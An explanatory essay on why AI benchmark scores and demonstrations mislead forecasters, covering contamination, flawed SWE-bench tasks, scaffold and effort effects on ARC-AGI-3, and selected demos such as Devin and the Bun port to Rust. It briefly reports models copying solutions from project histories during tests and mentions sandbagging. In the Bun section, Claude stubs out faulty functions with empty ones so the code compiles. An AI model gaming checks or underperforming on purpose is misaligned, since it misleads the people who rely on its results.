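Rewording is a bigger problem for the check. As Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI Snake Oil, it would miss a question whose names and numbers had changed. Spiesberger and colleagues later measured this by running OpenAI's method on the paraphrases they had found in Olmo's data. It caught 6.5% of the Codeforces paraphrases and 0.3% of the MBPP paraphrases. Anthropic's published procedure for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, caught less than 1% of each. All the methods they tried, combined, caught 11% of the Codeforces paraphrases and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

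The recalculated scores are also hard to interpret. No one has taken only the remaining 61% of an LSAT, so there are no human scores for comparison, and the removed questions may have been the hardest. On AMC 12, a high-school mathematics contest, GPT-4 got 42% of the flagged questions right and none of the unflagged ones, while on some other exams it did better on the unflagged questions. Those differences could come from memory or from the difficulty of the questions.

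There is little evidence that memorized questions inflated the bar exam result. OpenAI's check flagged none of the exam's questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor inferred from OpenAI's description that its collaborators had probably put together a new exam. There are stronger reasons to doubt the 90th-percentile score.

### Splitting questions by date

Testers who can't search the training data can compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text it learned from. When GPT-4 came out, Horace He pointed out that it solved 10 out of 10 easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and 0 out of 10 recent ones. If the ten solved problems had been a random selection from the twenty, the chance of all ten being old ones would have been about 1 in 185,000.

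Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September and none from after 12 September, which matches its September 2021 training cutoff. It could also produce a link to the contest where a problem had appeared when given only the problem's title. OpenAI's Codeforces result was not inflated, because the company had used recent problems, and GPT-4 did very badly on them. For most of the other exams, there was no clean way to separate old questions from new ones.

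Splitting questions by date has often shown no such sharp drop for newer models. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on competitive programming problems, and all six models' scores changed gradually as the dividing year moved forward. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent drop on recent exams. In *FIRE-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to rediscover published scientific findings, and they did not do consistently better on work from before the cutoff once the researchers adjusted for difficulty. That comparison uses only 40 tasks, and its margins of error are wide.

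The effect can still be large when a test asks about events. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tests whether models can forecast the news. In its clearest case, removing 65 questions that had opened before the model's cutoff lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 52.7%. The model may already have known the outcomes of those questions.

A smooth curve rules out one sudden gain from memory, but not practice on near-identical questions, since a new problem in a familiar pattern is as easy as an old one. The training cutoff can also be wrong. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work showing that a model's effective cutoff often differs from the one its developer reports.

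A lower score on new questions doesn't always mean a model had memorized the old ones, because the new questions may be harder. A model in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) scored 58.5% on older problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, but 36.7% on the 30 problems from 2025, after its training cutoff. The paper attributes the drop to the model failing to finish its reasoning. The model finished 62% of the old problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and it correctly answered every new problem it finished. This suggests the new problems were harder, but a model that partly remembers a solution might also finish sooner, so the completion rates don't rule out memorization.

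### Writing new questions or changing old ones

Differences in difficulty are less of a worry if the new questions are written to match the old test closely. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had human writers produce GSM1k, a new test modelled on GSM-8K, without help from AI. The team matched the number of steps in each solution and the size of the answers, and kept 1,205 problems. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. People solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was no harder.

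The worst models lost about 8 points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families of smaller models showed a drop at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Even the models with large drops were not relying only on memorized answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. The developers might have cleaned the training data more carefully, or the models might have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the questions hardly helped. The researchers leaned towards the second, because Mistral's largest model showed no gap and the company seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. In the formula, this is the case where *a* is close to *m*. The result is encouraging about those models' arithmetic, but we can infer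 little from it about current models on difficult tests, where *a* may be well below *m*.

Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Besides testing deliberately contaminated models, Xiao and Cheng compared the results of 47 public models on original and reworded versions of four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM-8K. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Ranking the models on newly written questions gave a correlation of 0.972. Both checks showed an unusual advantage on the original questions in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

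This is reassuring for someone choosing between those models, most of which are now old, but less so for a forecaster. The method compares models with each other, so it can't detect score inflation that they all share. If that inflation grows over time, it will look like progress across the whole field.

Rewording questions can also mislead in either direction. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, rewording lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 points because the new endings were harder. Singh's models kept an advantage of 3.2 to 10.3 points after he reworded the tasks, and of 2.8 to 5.6 points after he changed their structure. They had learned a fact that answered every version of the question, whereas Schaeffer's small models had memorized whole solutions word for word and lost everything when the wording changed.

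Keeping a test private is the most direct protection, but not a complete one. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies whose commercial models they tested. They thought it unlikely that the companies would train on it, but held back some problems as a precaution. Outsiders also can't check a private test for mistakes, which turned out to be common in two public benchmarks that companies had relied on heavily.

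### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks taken from real software projects. A model reads a report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the project's code, and writes a fix. Hidden automatic tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after software engineers had screened the tasks. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tasks.

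OpenAI selected the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked the tasks that were hardest for models. Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one case, a working fix failed unless it included a function named `get_annotation`. Other tests checked for extra features that the description had left out.

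Such flaws lower scores, but OpenAI also found contamination, which raises them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about the option from a later version of the software.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and its solution. This is strong evidence that all three had seen some of the material, but weaker evidence for OpenAI's further claim that higher scores "increasingly reflect" exposure, because the company published no estimate of how many points exposure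 had added. The research organization Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark with its own scaffold, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which its probes had found less contamination, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, put the share at 27.4%, while engineers put it at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks in the full set unsolvable.

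If every task that OpenAI called broken were impossible, no model could have scored above about 73%. The best model scored 80.3%, so models must have passed some of those tasks. One reason is that some broken tasks are too easy. Engineers judged that the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was that their tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. This can't fully explain the score, because excluding those tasks would still leave a limit of about 75%. Models may also have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered the fixes.

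Models may also have copied answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had found solutions in the projects' change histories. This inflates scores in the same way as contamination, but differs from it because the models found the answers during the test rather than in training.

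### How these faults distort a forecast

If contamination adds the same number of points to every model's score, the trend keeps its slope but is too high. If it adds ten points and models really improve by five points a year, a forecaster will predict that models reach any given level two years earlier than they actually will.

A constant *share* of seen questions has a different effect. If models have always seen 30% of a test, only the other 70% can register an improvement, and the trend comes out too flat. If the share grows as the test gets older, the trend comes out too steep. The table below shows both cases for a model series whose accuracy on new questions rises by five points a year, with 95% accuracy on seen questions:

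| Year | Accuracy on new questions | Score if 30% seen throughout | Score if share seen grows from 0 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 70.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 74% | 68% |
| 2 | 70% | 77.5% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The two scores are the same in year 3, but they lead to different forecasts. A straight line through the last column reaches 90% after another 1.3 years, while a line through the column with a constant share takes 2.6 years. Accuracy on new questions takes three years to reach 90%.

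This share could plausibly grow for any public test, because copies and discussions of it accumulate online and each new model trains on later text. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly argues that progress on a contaminated benchmark diverges from progress in the underlying skill. OpenAI's audits did not measure how exposure changed from one model to the next, so a forecaster can't subtract its effect from the SWE-bench trend. A better check is to give several generations of models a newly written test and see whether the gap between their scores on old and new questions has widened.

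Broken questions lower the highest score a model can legitimately reach. If 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible and the rest are sound, a model that works everything out for itself can't score above about 84%. A score of 80.9% would then mean that it had solved 97% of the sound tasks, or 89% if it had also passed 31 of the flawed ones. A forecaster who took the slow rise from 74.9% to 80.9% as a sign that AI progress was slowing would have mistaken a shortage of solvable tasks for a limit on AI capability. Scores well above 84% would be suspicious, because a model could reach them only by guessing or remembering requirements that the tasks don't state.

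## How prompts, tools and effort change the score

The same model can get very different scores on a benchmark, even when the questions are sound and no model has seen them. The tester chooses the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computing power, and each choice can change the score by more than a new model release does.

### Prompts, sampling and repeated attempts

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four programs that testers commonly use for it. All four show the model the question and its four options, but two also tell it to think step by step, while the others only specify how to write the answer. The default temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, is 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the fourth.

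Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 answers on 198 questions. Epoch AI did not consider this difference statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

Prompts used to affect scores more than they do now. A model that writes out its reasoning can build on intermediate results, but older models often had to be told to do this or shown worked examples. Today's reasoning models do it unprompted, so the wording of the prompt makes little difference on simple tests, though it still makes a large difference on long tasks with tools.

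Testers can also let a model try more than once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's leading model of September 2026, includes results on SRE-Bench, where a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four (1 − 0.441⁴). Sol evidently failed many of the same tasks every time. A score "within four attempts" is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt worked, which is harder for legal advice than for a program that either runs or crashes.

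In majority voting, the tester takes the model's most common answer, so no one has to recognize the right one. Suppose a model answers a two-option question correctly 60% of the time. A majority vote over 8 attempts, with ties broken at random, is right 71% of the time, and a vote over 64 is right about 95% of the time. If the model usually gets a question wrong, voting makes it wrong more often. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of votes, and developers have changed that number. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, OpenAI used 64 attempts for o1's majority-vote score on the mathematics contest AIME and 8 for o3's. Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA, according to the same post. This matters much less, since averaging more runs makes a score more precise without making it higher.

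### Scaffolds, providers and budgets

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Epoch AI found that no other choice in the test setup mattered as much. The best published score on the benchmark rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI audited it. A forecaster who compared an old score from a poor scaffold with a new one from a good scaffold could easily mistake the scaffold's effect for a year of progress.

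The company that runs the model can affect the score even more. Testers of open models often rent access from a hosting company, and Epoch AI compared such hosts on GPQA Diamond. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reads Epoch AI's chart as showing that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst. Some hosts refused requests that came too fast, and others returned empty or cut-off answers. Epoch AI retried each failed question up to three times before counting it as wrong, which is stricter than its rule for the scores it normally publishes, so the low figures mostly show unreliable service. One host never received the instruction that set how hard gpt-oss should reason, and the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI also found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model, which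 is one reason to distrust an open model's scores in its first weeks.

Effort is usually measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. When AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million per task, performance on software engineering tasks rose by about 25%. In AISI's own set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved around 8% of the tasks only after the limit reached 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks needed up to 50 million.

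### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games made by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. The games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

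ARC Prize originally ranked models without custom scaffolds because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who had built software around it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an experiment with Duke University. With a hand-crafted scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

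But a minimal scaffold can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ranking, which OpenAI thought was too low. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol saw its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping older text, used compaction, which replaces it with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

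François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." The headline's claim is less well supported, because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games, while Claude Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the official ranking, which uses games that ARC Prize does not publish.

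When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, ARC Prize therefore tested it in two ways. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own features for managing a long conversation, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results on the unpublished games:

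| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

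The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The Adapter scored 36 points higher than the Standard harness at max effort and 45 points higher at high effort. Effort made a large difference with the Standard harness, although Astra unexpectedly did better with no reasoning than with a little. Effort hardly mattered with the Adapter, partly because scores were already close to 100%. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% could well be luck.

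The bottom row is the most surprising. With reasoning switched off, there was presumably little reasoning to preserve, yet the Adapter still raised the score by more than 60 points. This suggests that compaction, or something else in how the Adapter handles the conversation, accounts for much of the gain. The published results don't separate the effect of compaction from that of preserving reasoning.

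OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. According to a footnote, OpenAI's harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance", and the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. By this account, the Standard harness limits the model in a way that customers would never encounter, so the higher score is the realistic one.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike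 most of the real world.

The 99.9% score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn these games. The Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and any developer can use the same features. It also seems odd to test a system's ability to learn while taking away the form of memory it was trained to use. The 62.7% score is better for ranking Astra against other models on the same harness, but it is much too low as an estimate of Astra's ability.

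OpenAI's launch table compared scores from different harnesses, putting Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had repeated the comparison without a caveat. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, so the improvement over Sol is 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large. OpenAI's own July result for Sol, 38.3% with similar settings, would have been a fairer comparison for the 99.9%, although it came from different games.

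### Why an early score is often a lower bound

If a model solves a problem that it has not seen before, and does not cheat or guess, then it is able to solve it. If it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. Someone may find a better combination next month. So, leaving aside chance and contamination:

> capability ≥ best score in any set-up tried so far

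Sol's parameters stayed the same in July while its score nearly tripled.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates the size of such gains from published results on five kinds of improvement: tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and new training data for fine-tuning. Since these help on different tasks, the paper converts each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to raise the score as much. A prompting method with a gain of 5 raises a benchmark score as much as training the model with five times the compute. Most of the methods had gains above 5, and some above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Multiplying these factors together could overstate the combined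 gain, because two methods may fix the same weakness.

Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and some of the techniques behind the gains have since become standard features. Using more compute when the model is run can still raise scores substantially. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submission of answers, all with one simple scaffold. It calls its results "a conservative lower bound" because it left out more elaborate methods, such as searching through many solutions with a program that checks them. The gains varied by subject and were weak on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, perhaps because a model that lacks a medical fact can't reason its way to it, though the grader or the scaffold may also explain the result. Forecasters therefore can't correct every score by adding the same allowance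 for better elicitation.

Larger token budgets and better scaffolds help some models more than others, which also distorts trends. AISI found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones. If testers keep the same limit for years, they will underestimate each new model by more than the last, and the trend will look too flat. AISI accepts this distortion in its own measurements of cybersecurity progress. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens so that results are comparable, and ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* quotes its explanation that without the limit success rates would be so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate." (A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate.) A poor scaffold has the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker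 models, so a poor one lowers old models' scores much more than new models' and makes progress look too fast.

Evaluators now treat elicitation as part of the measurement. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports that METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, regards its published figures as reasonable lower bounds. AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a protocol for elicitation experiments that AISI published in July 2025 with the aim of "calibrating AI risk assessment". Epoch AI advises testers to use one standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find the best that AI can do. The second approach takes more engineering work and makes results harder to reproduce.

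Academic papers often test models without drawing out their full abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published evaluations in five applied fields, describes tests without tools or scaffolds as typical of the literature. It cites work by METR on certain long tasks in which elicitation mattered much more than the model version. A paper that reports what "AI cannot do" after such a test has usually shown what one model could not do with very little help. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and then even careful elicitation can leave the score too low.

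### When a score overstates what users get

Developers choose which results to publish and have good reason to pick flattering set-ups, so a forecaster can't assume that every score is too low.

Tuning can raise a model's reported score even when no set-up is better than another. If a tester tries ten equally good set-ups, and chance moves each result by about two points (one standard deviation), the best result will on average be about three points above the model's true level. Readers who see only that result will mistake the three points of luck for skill. OpenAI's launch table for Astra has a mild form of this problem because it gives each model's maximum score at any effort level. On ARC-AGI-3 the Adapter runs averaged 98.3%, so choosing the best added only 1.6 points, but the choice would matter more on a noisier test.

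A tuned scaffold can also contain part of the solution, as in the Duke experiment. The Next Web reported a claim that a scaffold built by the chip company Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. This claim is harder to judge. If the scaffold is general, Opus 5 was a far better player than its official score suggested, and much of Astra's apparent lead was due to software. If Nvidia's engineers wrote in what they knew about the games, the result is better evidence of their knowledge than of Opus 5's ability.

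Some published scores come from settings that customers can't use. OpenAI at one point raised Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher score came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not offer commercially, and the company told Fortune it was looking into reverting the change. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that models, scaffolds and grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch. Either way, readers can't tell what changed unless the company says so. OpenAI warns on the launch page that its research environment may give slightly different output from ChatGPT, which has other prompts and tools.

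The twelve Astra runs cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, all above the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. High prices tend to fall, though. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, at $200 a task. Gemini 3 Pro later matched that score for 49 cents a task, about a four-hundredth of the price. An expensive score is a poor guide to what people can do with AI today, since few would pay that much, but it may be a good early sign of what they will be able to do cheaply in a year or two.

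### What makes two scores comparable

Published tables often put incompatible results side by side. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, only two of the SWE-bench Verified scores in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, both for earlier Claude models, could be compared with each other. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3, while OpenAI ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of technical problems. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on the missing 23.

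For a later tester to repeat a measurement, or at least to know why a new score differs, a report has to state:

- the exact model version, the date, and the company and interface through which the tester reached it
- the version of the benchmark, and any tasks left out
- the full prompt, including worked examples, and the sampling settings
- the scaffold, its tools, and whether anyone adapted it to the benchmark
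- the reasoning level, the token or time limit, and the cost
- the number of attempts, and whether the score is an average, a vote or the best of several
- the grader, and how it treated refusals, errors and cut-off answers
- how many set-ups the tester tried before choosing this one, and the margin of error

Publishing some details of how a test was run is already normal practice. ARC Prize publishes its model settings, replays of each game, and costs at retail prices. Epoch AI shares its code, and its *Benchmarking hub update* says that it stores the prompt, response and score for every question. But developers rarely say how many set-ups they tried, and without that number nobody can estimate how much of a record score is luck.

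Full disclosure can show that two scores are not comparable. To make them comparable, someone has to run the old model again in the new set-up while the model is still available. Testers need a similar overlap when they replace one version of a benchmark with another. ARC Prize now plans to report labelled results from both harnesses on its leaderboard, so that a forecaster can follow either series without mixing them.

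## What one practical demonstration shows

People who demonstrate a system usually show a success without saying how many failures came before it, whereas a benchmark score counts both failures and successes.

A demonstration may support any of three claims: that the system can do the task at all, that it does the task reliably, and that it could do similar tasks. At GPT-4's launch, Greg Brockman showed that it could turn a photo of one simple sketch into a website. Viewers learned much less about how often this would work, and almost nothing about whether GPT-4 could build a website for a bank. People who want to use a system need it to be reliable, but a forecaster can learn something even from a single success if no earlier system could do the task. The forecaster also needs to know how much trial and error it took to get that success.

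### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a system succeeds with probability *p* each time it tries, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is:

> P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that succeeds 5% of the time will fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So a presenter who is willing to try 20 times will get a success to film 64% of the time. The table compares this with the chance of ten successes in a row:

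| Success rate per try | At least one success in 5 tries | At least one in 20 tries | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | almost 0 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90% |

If the presenter tried 50 times, a system with a 5% success rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and a system with a 50% rate would be almost certain to. One filmed success therefore does little to distinguish the two.

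In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent, because models tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly. A presenter can get around this by trying different tasks. If a system always succeeds at 5% of tasks and always fails at the rest, repeating a failed task 20 times will never produce a success, but trying 20 different tasks gives a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. The presenter can then demonstrate that task live with no risk of failure. Brockman chose the opening task of his livestream in much this way.

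Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. If a system fails all *n* tries, the highest success rate compatible with this at the usual 95% confidence level is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is close to 3/*n* for more than a handful of tries. Three failures rule out only success rates above 63%. Twenty failures lower the limit to about 15%, so the system might still succeed one time in ten.

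A run of successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ten successes in ten attempts rule out, at 95% confidence, only success rates below about 74%, so the system could still fail one time in four. If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a system that completes each step 90% of the time will finish only about 35% of such jobs.

### Three demonstrations from 2023 and 2024

Soon after GPT-4's launch, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a long collection of examples from an early version of the model. GPT-4 drew a unicorn by writing graphics code, proved in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and explained how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The researchers made up many of the tasks themselves, which made memorization less likely, but they did not know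 what was in the training data. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal, and outsiders could not repeat the tests because OpenAI never released that version.

Most of the examples show one answer and no success rate. Where the researchers did measure one, GPT-4 looked much less impressive. It got sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right only 58% of the time when it had to answer without writing out the steps. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested how far such skills extended by giving GPT-4 and other models familiar tasks along with altered versions, such as addition in base nine. The models often had some success with the altered versions, but they did consistently worse than on the familiar ones.

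Google's video *Hands-on with Gemini* (December 2023) appeared to show the company's Gemini model watching a person draw and play games, and commenting aloud as it happened. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had shortened the model's answers and cut the delays. It then told Bloomberg that it had used still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In the video, Gemini recognizes rock, paper, scissors from three silent hand gestures, but a Google developer post with some of the prompts shows that Google gave it all three pictures together, with a typed hint that it was a game.

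Gemini could recognize a game from pictures and a hint, but the video was not evidence that the model could follow live video and talk about it. Google offered camera conversations in its Gemini app in 2025, so the video was fairly accurate about where the company was heading. However, a forecaster who took it at face value would have dated the ability more than a year too early.

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as the "first AI software engineer". In one video, Devin appeared to complete a paid job from the freelance site Upwork. A month later the programmer Carl Brown reviewed the footage on his YouTube channel, Internet of Bugs. The customer had asked for instructions for running an existing model on a cloud server, and Devin had not delivered them. Some of the bugs it fixed were in code it had written itself. Brown did the job in a little over half an hour, while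 the time stamps in the video suggested Devin took many hours.

Researchers at Answer.AI, a small laboratory, then used Devin for a month and published their results in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at 3 and failed at 14, and the other 3 had unclear results. The researchers could not predict which tasks would work, even when similar tasks had worked before. At a success rate of 15%, a company that tried ten tasks would have an 80% chance of getting at least one success to film. The video was a much worse guide to Devin's reliability than a figure in Cognition's own announcement, which reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, the benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn.

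### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

By 2026 demonstrations had become much more ambitious. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and originally wrote it in the language Zig. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes in Bun kept causing crashes and leaks. In May 2026 Sumner had Claude translate the whole program into Rust, a language that prevents many of those mistakes. In Bun's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had bought Bun, that he worked there, and that he had used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for much of the work.

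Claude wrote more than a million lines of code in 11 days, under close supervision. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files. He ran about 50 automated workflows, in which some copies of Claude wrote code and others looked for faults in it. For most of the 11 days he read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At one point, several copies were undoing each other's work. At another, Claude took an instruction to get the code to compile as permission to replace faulty functions with empty ones. Claude was working with the person who knew Bun best, so the demonstration doesn't show how an average engineer would have fared.

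Bun already had an unusually good test suite, with about a million checks. It was written in a third language, so the same checks could run on both the old and new versions. Anthropic's *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* reports that the port passed the entire suite before Sumner's team adopted it, and that 19 new faults appeared afterwards, all since fixed. It also explains that translation suits AI agents because the old code specifies what the new code should do, and agents can work on thousands of files at once. The result should therefore carry over to other translations with strong tests. It is weaker evidence about new software, where somebody first has to decide what the program should do.

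Passing the test suite shows that the new Bun behaves like the old one, which may be an undemanding standard. Andrew Kelley (2026) complained in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that the old code was poor, though as the creator of Zig he is not a neutral judge.

Some evidence comes from real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and Simon Willison quotes Sumner's remark that "barely anyone noticed". Tom Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, was less impressed. On 27 July, eleven weeks after Bun's last official release, the Rust version still had none, and the number of open changes proposed by the project's bot had risen from 1,277 on 9 July to 2,475. A cautious team might have good reasons to delay a release, and open proposals are not necessarily bug fixes, but the 11 days cover only the work up to the merge.

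The computing cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Lockwood points out that this doesn't seem to include the servers that ran the tests. It also leaves out Sumner's time. Anthropic puts the cost of a traditional port of this size at $3–4 million over four years. Even if that estimate is several times too high, the port was cheap for a company, though few volunteer projects could afford it.

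It is harder to say how selected this success was. *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* reports that on 5 May, while the work was under way, Sumner wrote that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He adopted the code nine days later. If the project had failed, he might never have written a long post about it, but hundreds of commenters had already noticed the code and would have known. Anthropic says that its developers translated ten software packages in a month, but does not say how many attempts they abandoned. Mike Krieger, who leads one of its teams, threw away the results of his first two runs and kept the third. That is a fine way to do this kind of work, but a forecaster should count it as one success in three attempts.

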